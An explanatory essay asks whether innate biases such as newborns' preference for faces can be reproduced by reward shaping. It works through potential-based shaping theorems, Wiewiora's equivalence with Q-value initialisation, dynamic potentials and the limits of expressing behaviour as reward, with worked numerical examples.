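# Whether attention biases and developmental timing reduce to reward shaping in principle

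## What does it mean to say that an innate bias is really a reward?

Newborn infants prefer looking at faces to looking at anything else. The preference appears within an hour of birth, according to the review *Face processing in animal models*, and three black squares arranged in an upside-down triangle are enough to trigger it. An innate bias is a tendency like this, which an animal has before it has had much chance to learn it. Such biases lead animals to attend to some things more than others, link some cues to some outcomes more readily, and learn certain things only at certain ages. In reward shaping, an engineer adds extra rewards to steer what a learning system learns. Innate biases reduce to reward shaping if one could remove a bias from an animal, leave the rest of the animal unchanged, and get the same result by choosing the right reward.

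At least two designs would make an infant look at faces. In the first, seeing a face is rewarding, so when the infant's eyes happen to land on one, the infant learns to look there again. In the second, a circuit detects face-like shapes and turns the eyes towards them by reflex, without any reward. This section calls the first the rewarded infant and the second the wired infant.

Both ideas appear in research on infants. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, describe a possible innate template, a rough map of facial features below the cortex, that would direct a newborn's gaze. They also argue that within weeks infants look at faces to get pleasant, responsive contact, and look away when a partner's face suddenly goes still. They think the two mechanisms may well work together, although they found no direct neural evidence for the template in primates.

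It would be convenient if the template came first and the social interest later, so that age alone could separate the two designs. Brain scans of awake infants do not support so neat a sequence. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025), in *Origins of Face Responses in the Human Cortex*, review work on three cortical regions, one of which responds in adults to the look of a face, another to its expression and a third to its personal significance. All three already responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes in infants of two to five months, with no sign that any region led the others. (Scans of the cortex leave open what happens below it, and a response in a "social" region is not yet a reward.)

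An infant rewarded for looking at faces and an infant wired to look at them may share a component. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on the theories of the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual structure in the midbrain that quickly picks out faces, motion and threats. Its output can drive innate behaviour, and the brain can also use it to construct reward signals. So the genes might specify a single face detector and connect it either to the eye muscles or to the reward system.

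### Reward, value and the learning rule

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can learn what to do by trial and error. At each moment the learner is in some *state*, meaning its situation as far as it can tell. It takes an *action*, enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens into that number. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each state, and the best policy collects the most reward over time.

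Later reward usually counts for less than immediate reward. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much. The *value estimate* V(s) is the learner's current prediction of the total discounted reward from state s onwards. A state's reward and value can differ. For example, a dark room that a parent is about to enter gives the infant no reward now, but its value may be high.

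A simple and widely used rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the value estimate after every step. *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online textbook chapter, gives it in this form, apart from small differences in notation:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the learner got (the reward plus the discounted value of the new state) and what it expected. The *learning rate* α, a small positive number, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

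Suppose an infant looking at a wall turns its eyes to a face and receives a reward of 1. Let α be 0.1 and γ 0.8, and let all value estimates start at zero. The prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of looking at the wall rises from 0 to 0.1, because a face may be one glance away. Suppose the face later acquires a value of 0.5. The same glance then gives an error of 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the value of looking at the wall rises to 0.23. In this way value spreads backwards to whatever comes before a reward. Footsteps that regularly precede a face become valuable even though they carry no reward themselves. To choose between actions, many learners keep a similar estimate, Q, for each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest Q.

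Singh, Lewis and colleagues connect these terms with psychology in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Reward in the technical sense corresponds to what psychologists call primary reward, whose effect evolution has fixed, while value estimates are the basis of learned or secondary reward. They also point out that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal. The brain produces the reward signal in response to an object such as food. The learner in the equations is therefore only part of the animal, and the rest of the body belongs to the learner's environment, which includes hunger as well as the weather.

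### Where a bias can sit if it is not a reward

Only one symbol in the learning rule stands for reward. A bias can enter by several other channels:

- **Initial values.** Some states or actions start with a high estimate, so that turning to a face looks promising before it has ever paid.
- **Architecture and inputs.** The senses and the wiring determine which situations the learner can tell apart. An infant that could not distinguish a face from a plate could learn nothing special about faces.
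- **Overt attention.** A reflex moves the eyes or the body and so changes which experiences the learner has. The wired infant belongs here.
- **Covert attention.** The eyes stay where they are, but some inputs count for more inside the learner.
- **Associability.** The learning rate differs from cue to cue, or from one pairing of cue and outcome to another, so that equal surprises leave unequal traces.
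- **Age-dependent learning rates and inputs.** Either one changes on a developmental schedule. A *critical period*, an age window in which experience has effects that the same experience later does not have, can arise in this way.

Each of these reduces to a reward if a change in r could produce the same effect. Whether it could depends heavily on what information the reward function may use, so three kinds of reward need separate names. An *environment reward* depends only on the current state of the world, the action and the next state. It might be 1 whenever a face is in view, for example. A *history-dependent reward* can also depend on the learner's age or past experience. It could be smaller for a face the infant has been staring at for a while, or drop to zero at six months. A *learner-dependent reward* can also depend on the learner's internal state, such as its current value estimates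 or what it is attending to. It could reward covert attention to a face while the eyes rest on something else, which an environment reward cannot do because nothing in the outside world has changed.

Textbook problems mostly use environment rewards, but Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the learner's entire history of observations and actions. A reward function that can depend on more information can imitate more biases, but it is also less surprising that it can do so.

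The comparison also needs a fixed learner, since otherwise one could remove a bias from one channel and reintroduce it through another. *Same learner* means a learner with the same architecture, inputs, initial values, learning rule and learning rates, so that only the reward differs. Singh and colleagues define their agents just as strictly, down to every parameter. The condition rules out giving the learner its own age as an extra input. Declaring age to be part of the state turns a reward that depends on age into an environment reward, but a learner that receives its age as an input can learn a separate policy for each age, which the original learner could not do.

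### What counts as the same result

Two learners can match in four ways, and the rewarded and the wired infant do not come out alike on all of them.

| Level of equivalence | What has to match | The two infants |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimal policy | The best possible behaviour under each learner's reward, whether or not the learner ever finds it | Different, if milk is the wired infant's only reward: its best policy has no use for faces as such |
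| Same final behaviour | What the learners do once learning has settled | Possibly the same: both look at faces |
| Same course of learning | Behaviour at every stage, from the first moment | Different: the rewarded infant has to find its first face by chance |
| Same behaviour in new situations | Behaviour in circumstances that neither learner has met before | Often different |

The third row reflects the fact that rewards act after the event. A newborn that has never seen a face has not yet received the reward that would teach it to look. If its initial values are neutral, no reward for seeing faces, however large, will direct its first glance. Raising the initial value of turning to a face would remove the difference, but that changes the learner rather than the reward.

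If faces now appear only when the infant pulls a cord, value spreads backwards from the face to the cord, so the rewarded infant can learn to pull it. The wired infant turns its eyes to a face once one is there, but has no reason to make one appear. Singh and colleagues mention the well-known finding that monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. An animal's willingness to work for a sight is much better evidence of reward than the time it spends looking, because both designs predict the looking.

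Changing what information the reward may depend on can also reverse the answer. In *Gaze following*, Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006) built a simulated infant much like the rewarded infant described above. It sits opposite a caregiver, with ten regions of space around them, and moves its gaze in time steps of about a quarter of a second. It gets a reward of 1 for seeing the caregiver's face or an interesting object, and nothing for seeing an empty region. It has no reflex that turns its eyes to faces. It first learned to keep returning its gaze to the caregiver and then, because the caregiver usually looked at the interesting object, to follow the caregiver's gaze.

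This works only because the reward fades. The longer the infant looks at one thing, the less rewarding it becomes, and the reward recovers once the infant looks elsewhere. Without the fading, as Triesch and colleagues point out, the best policy would be to stare at the caregiver forever. With their discount factor of 0.8, a face that always gives a reward of 1 makes endless staring worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and no other policy can beat that. With their default rate of fading, and time counted in steps, the reward drops to 0.37 after one step and to 0.05 after three, so endless staring is worth only about 1.4. An infant with this history-dependent reward therefore looks at faces but also looks away, which it would not do with the plain environment reward. Rewarding the turn towards the face instead of the sight of it would not fix the environment reward, because the best policy would then be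 to flick the eyes away and back as fast as they can move, which is no more lifelike.

Whether a change in learning rate can count as a change in reward depends on the level of equivalence. Once the estimates in the learning rule have settled, the average prediction error is zero, so V(s) = r + γV(s′) on average, and the learning rate no longer appears. In simple cases, the learning rate affects how quickly the estimates settle but not their final values, whereas a lasting change in reward changes those values.

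In a simulation by Ishikawa, Senju and Itakura (2020), *Learning Process of Gaze Following*, an infant chooses between following an adult's gaze, which is always rewarded, and looking at random, which is rewarded half the time. The adult's communicative cues scale the reward, and the infant's momentary state scales the learning rate. When the state was constant, the value of gaze following settled after about 1,600 trials. When the state varied from trial to trial, independently of the cues, the value took more than 2,000 trials to reach the same level. A permanently low motivation to communicate, which the model treats as a cut in the reward, lowered the final value from 1 to 0.8 and the rate of gaze following from 75 per cent to about 70. The variation in learning rate therefore slowed learning by several hundred trials but did not change the final behaviour, so no change in reward is needed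 to account for that behaviour. If the infant were most attentive on the trials with the largest rewards, however, those trials would weigh more heavily in the average and the final value would shift too. The parameters do not come from measurements of real infants, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

### Why the answer matters

Much of the current interest comes from people who want to know what is innate about human values. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as an existence proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless, and says AI researchers should find out how those functions work. If every channel in the list above reduces to reward, a complete list of innate rewards would describe everything innate about what people come to value. If some channels do not, that list would omit something, such as an attention bias that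 determines which experiences the rewards act on, or a timetable for learning. Byrnes's own theory, as Asterisk presents it, gives the innate part of the brain control over *when* the rest learns as well as what it learns from. Whether this control over timing also reduces to reward is part of the dispute.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) question whether a single number can express an animal's goals. They concede that one function can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one total, but they object that it cannot always capture limits. An animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk below some ceiling may do best by choosing at random, with even odds, whether to forage. Maximising a single expected reward never requires such randomness, because some policy without it always does at least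 as well. If they are right, some innate goals cannot be expressed as rewards, even before anyone considers attention or timing.

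## Which innate biases are provably the same as a shaping reward?

Initial values are the one non-reward source of bias for which this question has an exact mathematical answer. If an animal starts life with high value estimates for certain states and learns in a simple enough way, replacing those high estimates with a particular extra reward produces the same behaviour at every stage of learning. The argument combines a result about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged with a result about how those rewards affect a learner before it reaches that policy.

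### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards can easily produce unintended behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), show the same problem in a row of states with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step towards the goal gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting the learner gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting an extra 3 for each step back removes this gain.

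Ng, Harada and Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add to the original reward, for each move from s to s′, the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward is the discounted change in potential, which rewards the learner for moving to states of higher potential and penalizes it for moving to lower ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the theorem that adding this reward leaves the learner's optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential.

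The proof takes a few lines. Add up the extra rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one by the time it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the sequence gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The learner can't change the potential of its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. By the same reasoning, the true value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s).

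A potential-based reward can draw an infant towards faces without making faces valuable in themselves. For the infant in the previous section, let the potential be 1 when a face is in view and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.8. The infant then receives 0.8 for turning to a face, 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for each further step of looking, and −1 for turning away. If it turns to the face and stares forever, its total discounted reward is 0.8 − 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Under the plain reward of 1 per step, the total for endless staring was 5.

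### Why other forms are not safe everywhere

The theorem's converse also holds. Among extra rewards that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, only potential-based ones are safe in every possible world, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. When γ is below 1, if an extra reward is not potential-based, there are two routes of equal length between the same two states that collect different bonuses. One can then build a world in which the original reward slightly favours one route and the bonus favours the other by more.

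Bahrpeyma warns against reading too much into the converse, which is about all worlds at once. Someone who knows more about the world, or puts other limits on the bonus, has more options. For example, Forbes and colleagues constructed curiosity bonuses for tasks of limited length that reward novelty early and subtract all of that reward before the task ends. These bonuses depend on the learner's history but don't change the best policy. Animals live in a narrow range of worlds, so an innate bonus that would mislead them in other worlds may do no harm.

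Shaping can change which action is best when a task ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the learner chooses between two actions that both end the task, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. Their end states have potentials of 1,000 and 10 respectively, and the starting state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the learner picks the wrong action. This happens because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) in the sum above remains when a task stops at step T, and it depends on what the learner did. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run ends in, even if the run merely hits a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential on runs that pass through it.

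The leftover term matters less the longer the run. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) bounds it at 4 per cent of the largest potential for a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. For an animal that makes several decisions a second and lives for years, the term is negligible at the end of life. It may not be negligible at the end of a hunt or a feed if the animal treats each as a separate task.

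### A head start in value and a shaping reward give the same learner

The theorem compares best policies, which is the weakest of the four levels of equivalence. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved something much stronger about a standard method called Q-learning. It applies the learning rule from the previous section to actions instead of states:

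Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action available in the new state. The learner is *tabular*, meaning it stores a separate number for each action in each state.

Take two such learners that differ in one respect each way. The *shaped* learner starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the extra reward F. The *primed* learner receives no extra reward, but its estimates for every action in state s start at Φ(s). Suppose that at some moment each of the primed learner's estimates exceeds the shaped learner's by exactly Φ(s), as it does at the start. Now give both the same experience. The primed learner's prediction error is

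r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

where Q stands for the shaped learner's estimates. Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can come out of the maximum, which leaves r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The first bracket is F, and the whole expression is the shaped learner's prediction error. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount, the gap between them is still Φ(s), and the argument repeats for the next experience and all later ones.

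Suppose state A leads only to B, and B leads only to G, where the run ends with a reward of 10. The potentials of A, B and G are 1, 2 and 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Both learners go from A to B to G, and on the next run from A to B again.

| Move | Extra reward F | Shaped learner's error | Its new estimate | Primed learner's error | Its new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.8 | A: 0.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | A: 1.4 |
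| B→G | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 − 2 + 0 − 0 = 8 | B: 4 | 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 | B: 6 |
| A→B | 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 + 0.9 × 4 − 0.4 = 4.0 | A: 2.4 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 1.4 = 4.0 | A: 3.4 |

The two learners' estimates always differ by 1 for A and by 2 for B. If learning continues, the shaped learner's estimates settle at 8 for both states, while the primed learner's settle at 9 for A and 10 for B, which are the true values without shaping.

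Wiewiora's second theorem shows that the two learners, which have equal prediction errors, also have the same probability of choosing each action at every step, provided they choose by comparing value estimates. Adding the same number to the estimates of all available actions doesn't affect that choice. Because the learners' action probabilities and prediction errors are identical, an observer could tell them apart only by measuring their rewards or value estimates.

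A bias in the starting values of *states* reduces to reward in the strict sense. The reward that replaces it is an environment reward, since it depends only on the old state and the new one. Nothing else about the learner changes, and the biased and rewarded versions match throughout learning.

### Which learners the proof covers

Wiewiora points out that nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random choices, and choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimate. The condition would exclude an animal that abandons a feeding place once the place's estimated value falls below some fixed level. The primed animal would stay longer than the shaped one, because its estimates are higher throughout.

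The learning rule matters more. Wiewiora's result extends to close relatives of Q-learning, but some learners keep no value estimates, so they have no starting values that could be equivalent to a shaping reward. A policy-gradient learner, for example, raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the total reward that followed it. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the effect of a potential on such a learner when rewards are not discounted. From any moment on, the shaped total equals the original total minus the potential of the current state. The amount subtracted is the same whichever action the learner takes, so its effect on the updates averages to zero. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) also proves that potential-based shaping does not change the expected updates, and adds that it can make them noisier.

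The equivalence also depends on how the learner stores its estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that it does not extend without qualification to nonlinear neural networks. It does hold if the network's output is added to a fixed, untrained term Φ(s), because the errors and the resulting changes to the network then match those of the shaped learner. An innate bias in a brain might instead sit in the initial strengths of the connections that learning then alters. Those connections serve many states, so the first lesson about faces might also shift what the animal expects from flowers. A network without the bias that received an equal reward would start from different connection strengths, so the effects of learning would spread differently. Wiewiora's proof relies on a table with separate entries to rule this out.

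### Biases towards an action

The potential adds the same amount to every action in a state, so the primed learner's first choice there is as undirected as the shaped learner's. Raising the value of having a face in view does not make an infant's first glance more likely to land on one. It affects behaviour only after the infant has happened to turn to a face, when the high value of the new state makes the infant more likely to repeat that turn. The wired infant has a different kind of bias, which favours a particular action, because a reflex directs even its first glance.

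Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan tried in 2003 to cover such cases by letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state. This works if the learner adds the potentials back to its estimates whenever it chooses an action. Suppose that in some state turning to a face is truly worth 5 and staying put is worth 4, and that the designer recommends turning by giving it a potential of 3 and staying a potential of 0. Shaping lowers each true value by its potential, so the learner's estimates settle at 2 for turning and 4 for staying. If it chose by these estimates alone, it would end up staying put. Adding the potentials back restores 5 and 4, so it turns. At birth, when all estimates are zero, the same addition makes it turn at once.

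That addition is itself a built-in preference for turning. According to Bahrpeyma, advice about actions is sound only if it changes how the learner chooses, and changing the reward alone is not enough. Starting values that are the same for every action in a state therefore reduce exactly to a reward. Starting values that favour one action over another may reduce to a reward in their effect on final behaviour, but no reward can reproduce their effect on the first choice, because the learner makes that choice before receiving any reward.

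### Potentials that change over time

Some innate preferences strengthen or fade as an animal grows, and a potential can also change over time. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the best policies remain the best as long as each state's potential is evaluated at the time the learner arrived there. The extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the arrival times in s and s′. The discounted sum of these rewards still telescopes, leaving only the starting state's potential at the starting time.

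They tested this with potentials that never settle. A Q-learner had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a cost of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the exit. In one version every state the learner entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another the random potential could be larger the farther the state lay from the exit, which on the whole encouraged the learner to go the wrong way. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, the learners found the 41-step route in every version, although the shaped ones took longer. People had assumed that a learner could not settle until its rewards did. (Engineers now make practical use of the result: in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images revises the potential all through training.)

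A changing potential breaks the equivalence with starting values. In the small example above, suppose that B's potential has risen from 2 to 4 by the time the learners first arrive there. The shaped learner's error is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and its estimate for going to B rises by 1.3. The learner primed with the original potentials still has an error of 0.8, and its estimate rises by 0.4. If A offered other actions, their estimates would not have changed in either learner, so the two might now rank the actions differently. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no starting values can replicate a changing potential, because values fixed before learning begins cannot reflect later changes. Resetting the estimates at each change would erase what the learner had learned since the previous one.

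Every head start in state value therefore has an equivalent shaping reward, but the converse fails when the shaping potential varies with age. It is a separate question whether such a history-dependent reward can also imitate learning that is possible only at certain ages, because a critical period changes how much the animal learns from an experience.

The guarantee still holds if the changing potential depends only on age. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, however, the reward is learner-dependent, and Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee then applies only to a larger system that includes the learner's internal state. The best policies in the original world might therefore change.

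### How much the starting values matter

None of these guarantees limits how long learning takes. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily without changing the end result. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when a learner has to find a goal it has never reached, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting values are too low. If they are optimistic and the world is predictable, the time grows only polynomially. An animal whose starting values are too low may therefore not live long enough to learn the task.

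The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action always earns a shaped reward of exactly zero, and every worse action earns less. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this is circular, because the designer would have to solve the task before helping the learner solve it. Evolution can avoid this circularity because the successes and failures of an animal's ancestors can set its starting values.

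*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that shaping can fail even with an ideal potential. Suppose all estimates start at the same number, Q₀. The first time the learner tries an action, that action's estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. If Q₀ is too high, the estimates fall even for good actions, and the learner has to try every action. If Q₀ is too low, the estimates rise even for poor actions, and the learner repeats whichever it happened to try first. On a 25 by 25 grid with the ideal potential, learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Learners that started at zero improved quickly but took a long time to stabilize, and a slightly pessimistic start removed that delay.

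Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In another grid task, with γ = 0.95 and a reward only at the goal, they combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with different constants. For each starting value, only one constant let the learner find the best route within 250,000 steps. For a starting value of 1, that constant changed the reward per step by only 0.05. Wiewiora's theorem explains why such a small change decides whether the learner succeeds. The successful constant is always −Q₀, which cancels the starting value, so all the successful combinations behave like the same unshaped learner, whose estimates start at exactly Φ.

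The constant can do harm at the end of a run, when the learner gets all of it back at once. When Müller and Kudenko gave a reward of −1 for every step in the grid, the matching constant lowered all potentials by 20, so any ending, including a time-out, gave the learner a bonus of about 20. Some learners found the goal very quickly, but others kept returning to an arbitrary square where an earlier run had timed out.

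The constant affects learning in tables as well as in networks, although Bahrpeyma presents its effect as a sign that deep networks depart from the idealised theory. Müller and Kudenko found the effect in networks on a task in which a car must rock its way out of a valley with a penalty of 1 per step. The constant that offset this penalty gave the best results. The effect was at least as clear in their tabular experiments, where Wiewiora's proof applies in full. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which does not cover the course of learning.

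### How long a head start lasts

In the worked example, each visit to B halves what remains of its head start of 2. After ten visits only about 0.002 is left, so the estimate comes almost entirely from experience. Q-learning reaches the true values from any starting point if the learning rate falls suitably and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. An innate bias of this kind therefore cannot change which policy is best or what a thorough learner does in the long run. If nothing good ever followed from seeing faces, an infant primed to value them would lose interest, but an infant who found the sight itself rewarding would not.

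The proviso is hard for real animals to meet, because a low starting value can keep an animal away from the experiences that would correct it. If a young monkey starts with a strongly negative estimate for being near snakes and never goes near one, the estimate may last for life, even where the local snakes are harmless. The equivalence still holds, because the matching shaping reward would also keep the monkey from learning that the snakes are harmless. The persistence of an innate fear is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that the fear is more than a starting value.

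A head start can also have lasting effects when several learners adapt to one another. Devlin and Kudenko had two Q-learners play a game in which the first could choose a safe outcome worth 5 or a risky one, worth 10 if both then picked the same action and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the learners coordinated on the outcome worth 10 less than a tenth of the time. They did so more often with random potentials that never settled and contained no useful advice. The shaping changed what the players tried early on, and so which stable joint policy they reached, but it did not change which joint policies were stable, meaning that neither player could gain by deviating alone. Earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko had shown that fixed potentials can also change which stable policy is reached, and that these remain equivalent to starting values when there are several learners. An infant and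 a caregiver also learn from each other, so a bias that would fade in an infant learning alone could still affect which of several routines the two develop.

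## Can some reward reproduce any behaviour, and what must that reward contain?

Wiewiora's equivalence covers starting values for states and little else. A cruder method is to record what the biased animal does and reward a second animal for doing the same. This covers almost any bias, provided the two animals only have to end up behaving alike.

### Paying for a match

Suppose a world has finitely many states, the learner can tell them all apart, and a target policy picks one action in each. Suppose also that the environment reward is 1 whenever the learner takes the target policy's action and 0 otherwise.

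A learner that always matches the target earns a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can do better, because no single reward exceeds 1. A mismatch t steps from now lowers the total by γᵗ, and no later reward can make up for it. With γ = 0.8, perfect matching earns 5, and one mismatch two steps from now lowers that by 0.64. The only optimal policy is therefore to match the target in every state the learner reaches.

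The argument doesn't depend on what the actions lead to. If the same actions began to lead to different states, matching would still earn 1 at every step. A reward for seeing faces can favour different behaviour when the surroundings change. With a mirror on the opposite wall, an infant could turn away from a face and still earn the reward by seeing one in the mirror.

Sometimes nobody can write the policy down, but a record exists of an expert following it. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) analyses a reward of 1 for each state-action pair in the record and 0 for all others. If the record is long, the expert would earn nearly 1 per step under this reward, so the best learner earns at least as much. To earn nearly 1 per step, a learner must agree with the expert for long stretches, which bring it into the states the expert usually occupies. Ciosek concludes that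 the learner and the expert spend their time in nearly the same states doing the same things.

His guarantee requires 6.4 million recorded steps for a problem with ten states, an expert whose behaviour stops depending on its starting point within about two steps, and a permitted discrepancy of 10 per cent. That is probably more than necessary, but someone who already knew the policy would need only ten entries.

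Ciosek's proof requires an expert that always does the same thing in the same state. No fixed reward can make random behaviour the only best policy, as Hamidi and Deacon's objection already implied. If an infant looks left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent, a reward of 1 for either glance makes that split no better than any other.

The difficulty disappears if the learner chooses at random, taking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Rewards of ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 for left and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 for right then produce exactly the infant's odds in a one-off choice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Advancement*, solved the general case by deriving every extra reward that turns such a learner's policy into a chosen target. There are infinitely many, and in the undiscounted case they treat, any two differ by what amounts to a potential-based shaping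 reward. An action that the target never takes would need a reward of minus infinity (ln 0), so with finite rewards this learner can approximate a reflex that never fails but cannot reproduce it exactly.

### Paying for a match with an animal that is still learning

Many innate biases alter how an animal learns, so the biased animal's policy keeps changing. A history-dependent reward can track these changes by containing a simulation of the biased animal. At each step, the reward function runs the simulation on the real learner's full experience so far, computes what the biased animal would do next, and returns 1 if the real learner does it.

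This is the best case for reduction. The simulation can include an attention bias, a learning rate that differs between cues or a critical period. For each of them there is then a reward under which acting like the biased animal pays more than anything else. If the biased animal eventually settles into fixed habits, the reward becomes an ordinary environment reward from then on, and a learner that keeps exploring can acquire those habits. (The learner must also be able to tell apart the situations that the biased animal treats differently, which the next section takes up.)

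The course of learning will not match. Suppose a learner has four possible actions, cares only about immediate reward, starts with all estimates at zero and breaks ties at random. An unrewarded action leaves its estimate at zero, so the learner makes an average of three wrong choices in each state before choosing the right one. Over ten states, that is an average of thirty mistakes, where the biased animal may have made none. As with the infant's first glance, a larger reward would not prevent these mistakes.

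The learner falls behind again whenever the simulated animal changes its habits. Suppose that in some state the learner has received a reward of 1 for the same action fifty times, with a learning rate of 0.1, so its estimate for that action is about 0.995. The simulated animal now switches to another action, for which the learner's estimate is still zero. If a mismatch gives a reward of 0, each repetition of the old action shrinks its estimate by a tenth but never brings it to zero, so a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate never switches. If a mismatch gives a reward of −1 instead, the learner switches after seven wrong choices. Both versions of the reward have the same best policies, but this learner adapts to the change only under the second.

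A learner-dependent reward could do better still by using the old estimate to set a penalty of 9, which pushes the estimate below zero in one step. Even this reward cannot take effect until the learner has made one wrong choice.

### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

The idea that reward can account for all purposeful behaviour is older than these constructions. The *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

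"Reward is Enough" grants in passing that one can encode any behaviour in a reward chosen to induce it, but its hypothesis is that the reward need not be chosen so carefully. A squirrel that only minimises hunger must learn to recognise good nuts, handle them, hide them, remember where they are and mislead rivals about the hiding places. On this hypothesis, many different simple rewards would require much the same abilities in a rich enough world. The paper lists attention among the abilities that might arise this way, and notes that turning the head to check for a predator takes energy and time, which a reward-maximising animal would have to weigh.

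An ability that arises this way is learned, however, and *Reward is enough* makes an exception for what an animal must have from birth. A newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues say that such knowledge comes before experience and so cannot be learned from it. They leave it to evolution or, in an artificial system, to the designer. They also don't guarantee how much experience learning will take, and say that its pace will depend on the learner's built-in biases. So even the paper that makes the boldest claim for reward does not claim that reward given during a lifetime could replace those biases at every stage of learning.

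The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* raises a practical objection. A bird's brain contains a circuit that evaluates its song, and the obvious reward is higher for better singing. But the same reward also affects how long the bird chooses to practise and how long it looks for food. A reward designed to match a target bird's behaviour would avoid this conflict by rewarding singing when that bird would sing and foraging when it would forage. Such a reward would have to include the bird's whole timetable as well as a standard for songs.

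### What no environment reward can express

The matching construction starts from a single target policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three other kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of events. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no environment reward can express in some worlds.

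One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. A more natural example has the same structure. Suppose a monkey picks fruit from the ground and from branches, and should use the same hand in both places, though either hand will do. If always using the right hand and always using the left are both best policies, then either hand is a best choice in either place. A monkey that uses its right hand on the ground and its left in the branches therefore does just as well.

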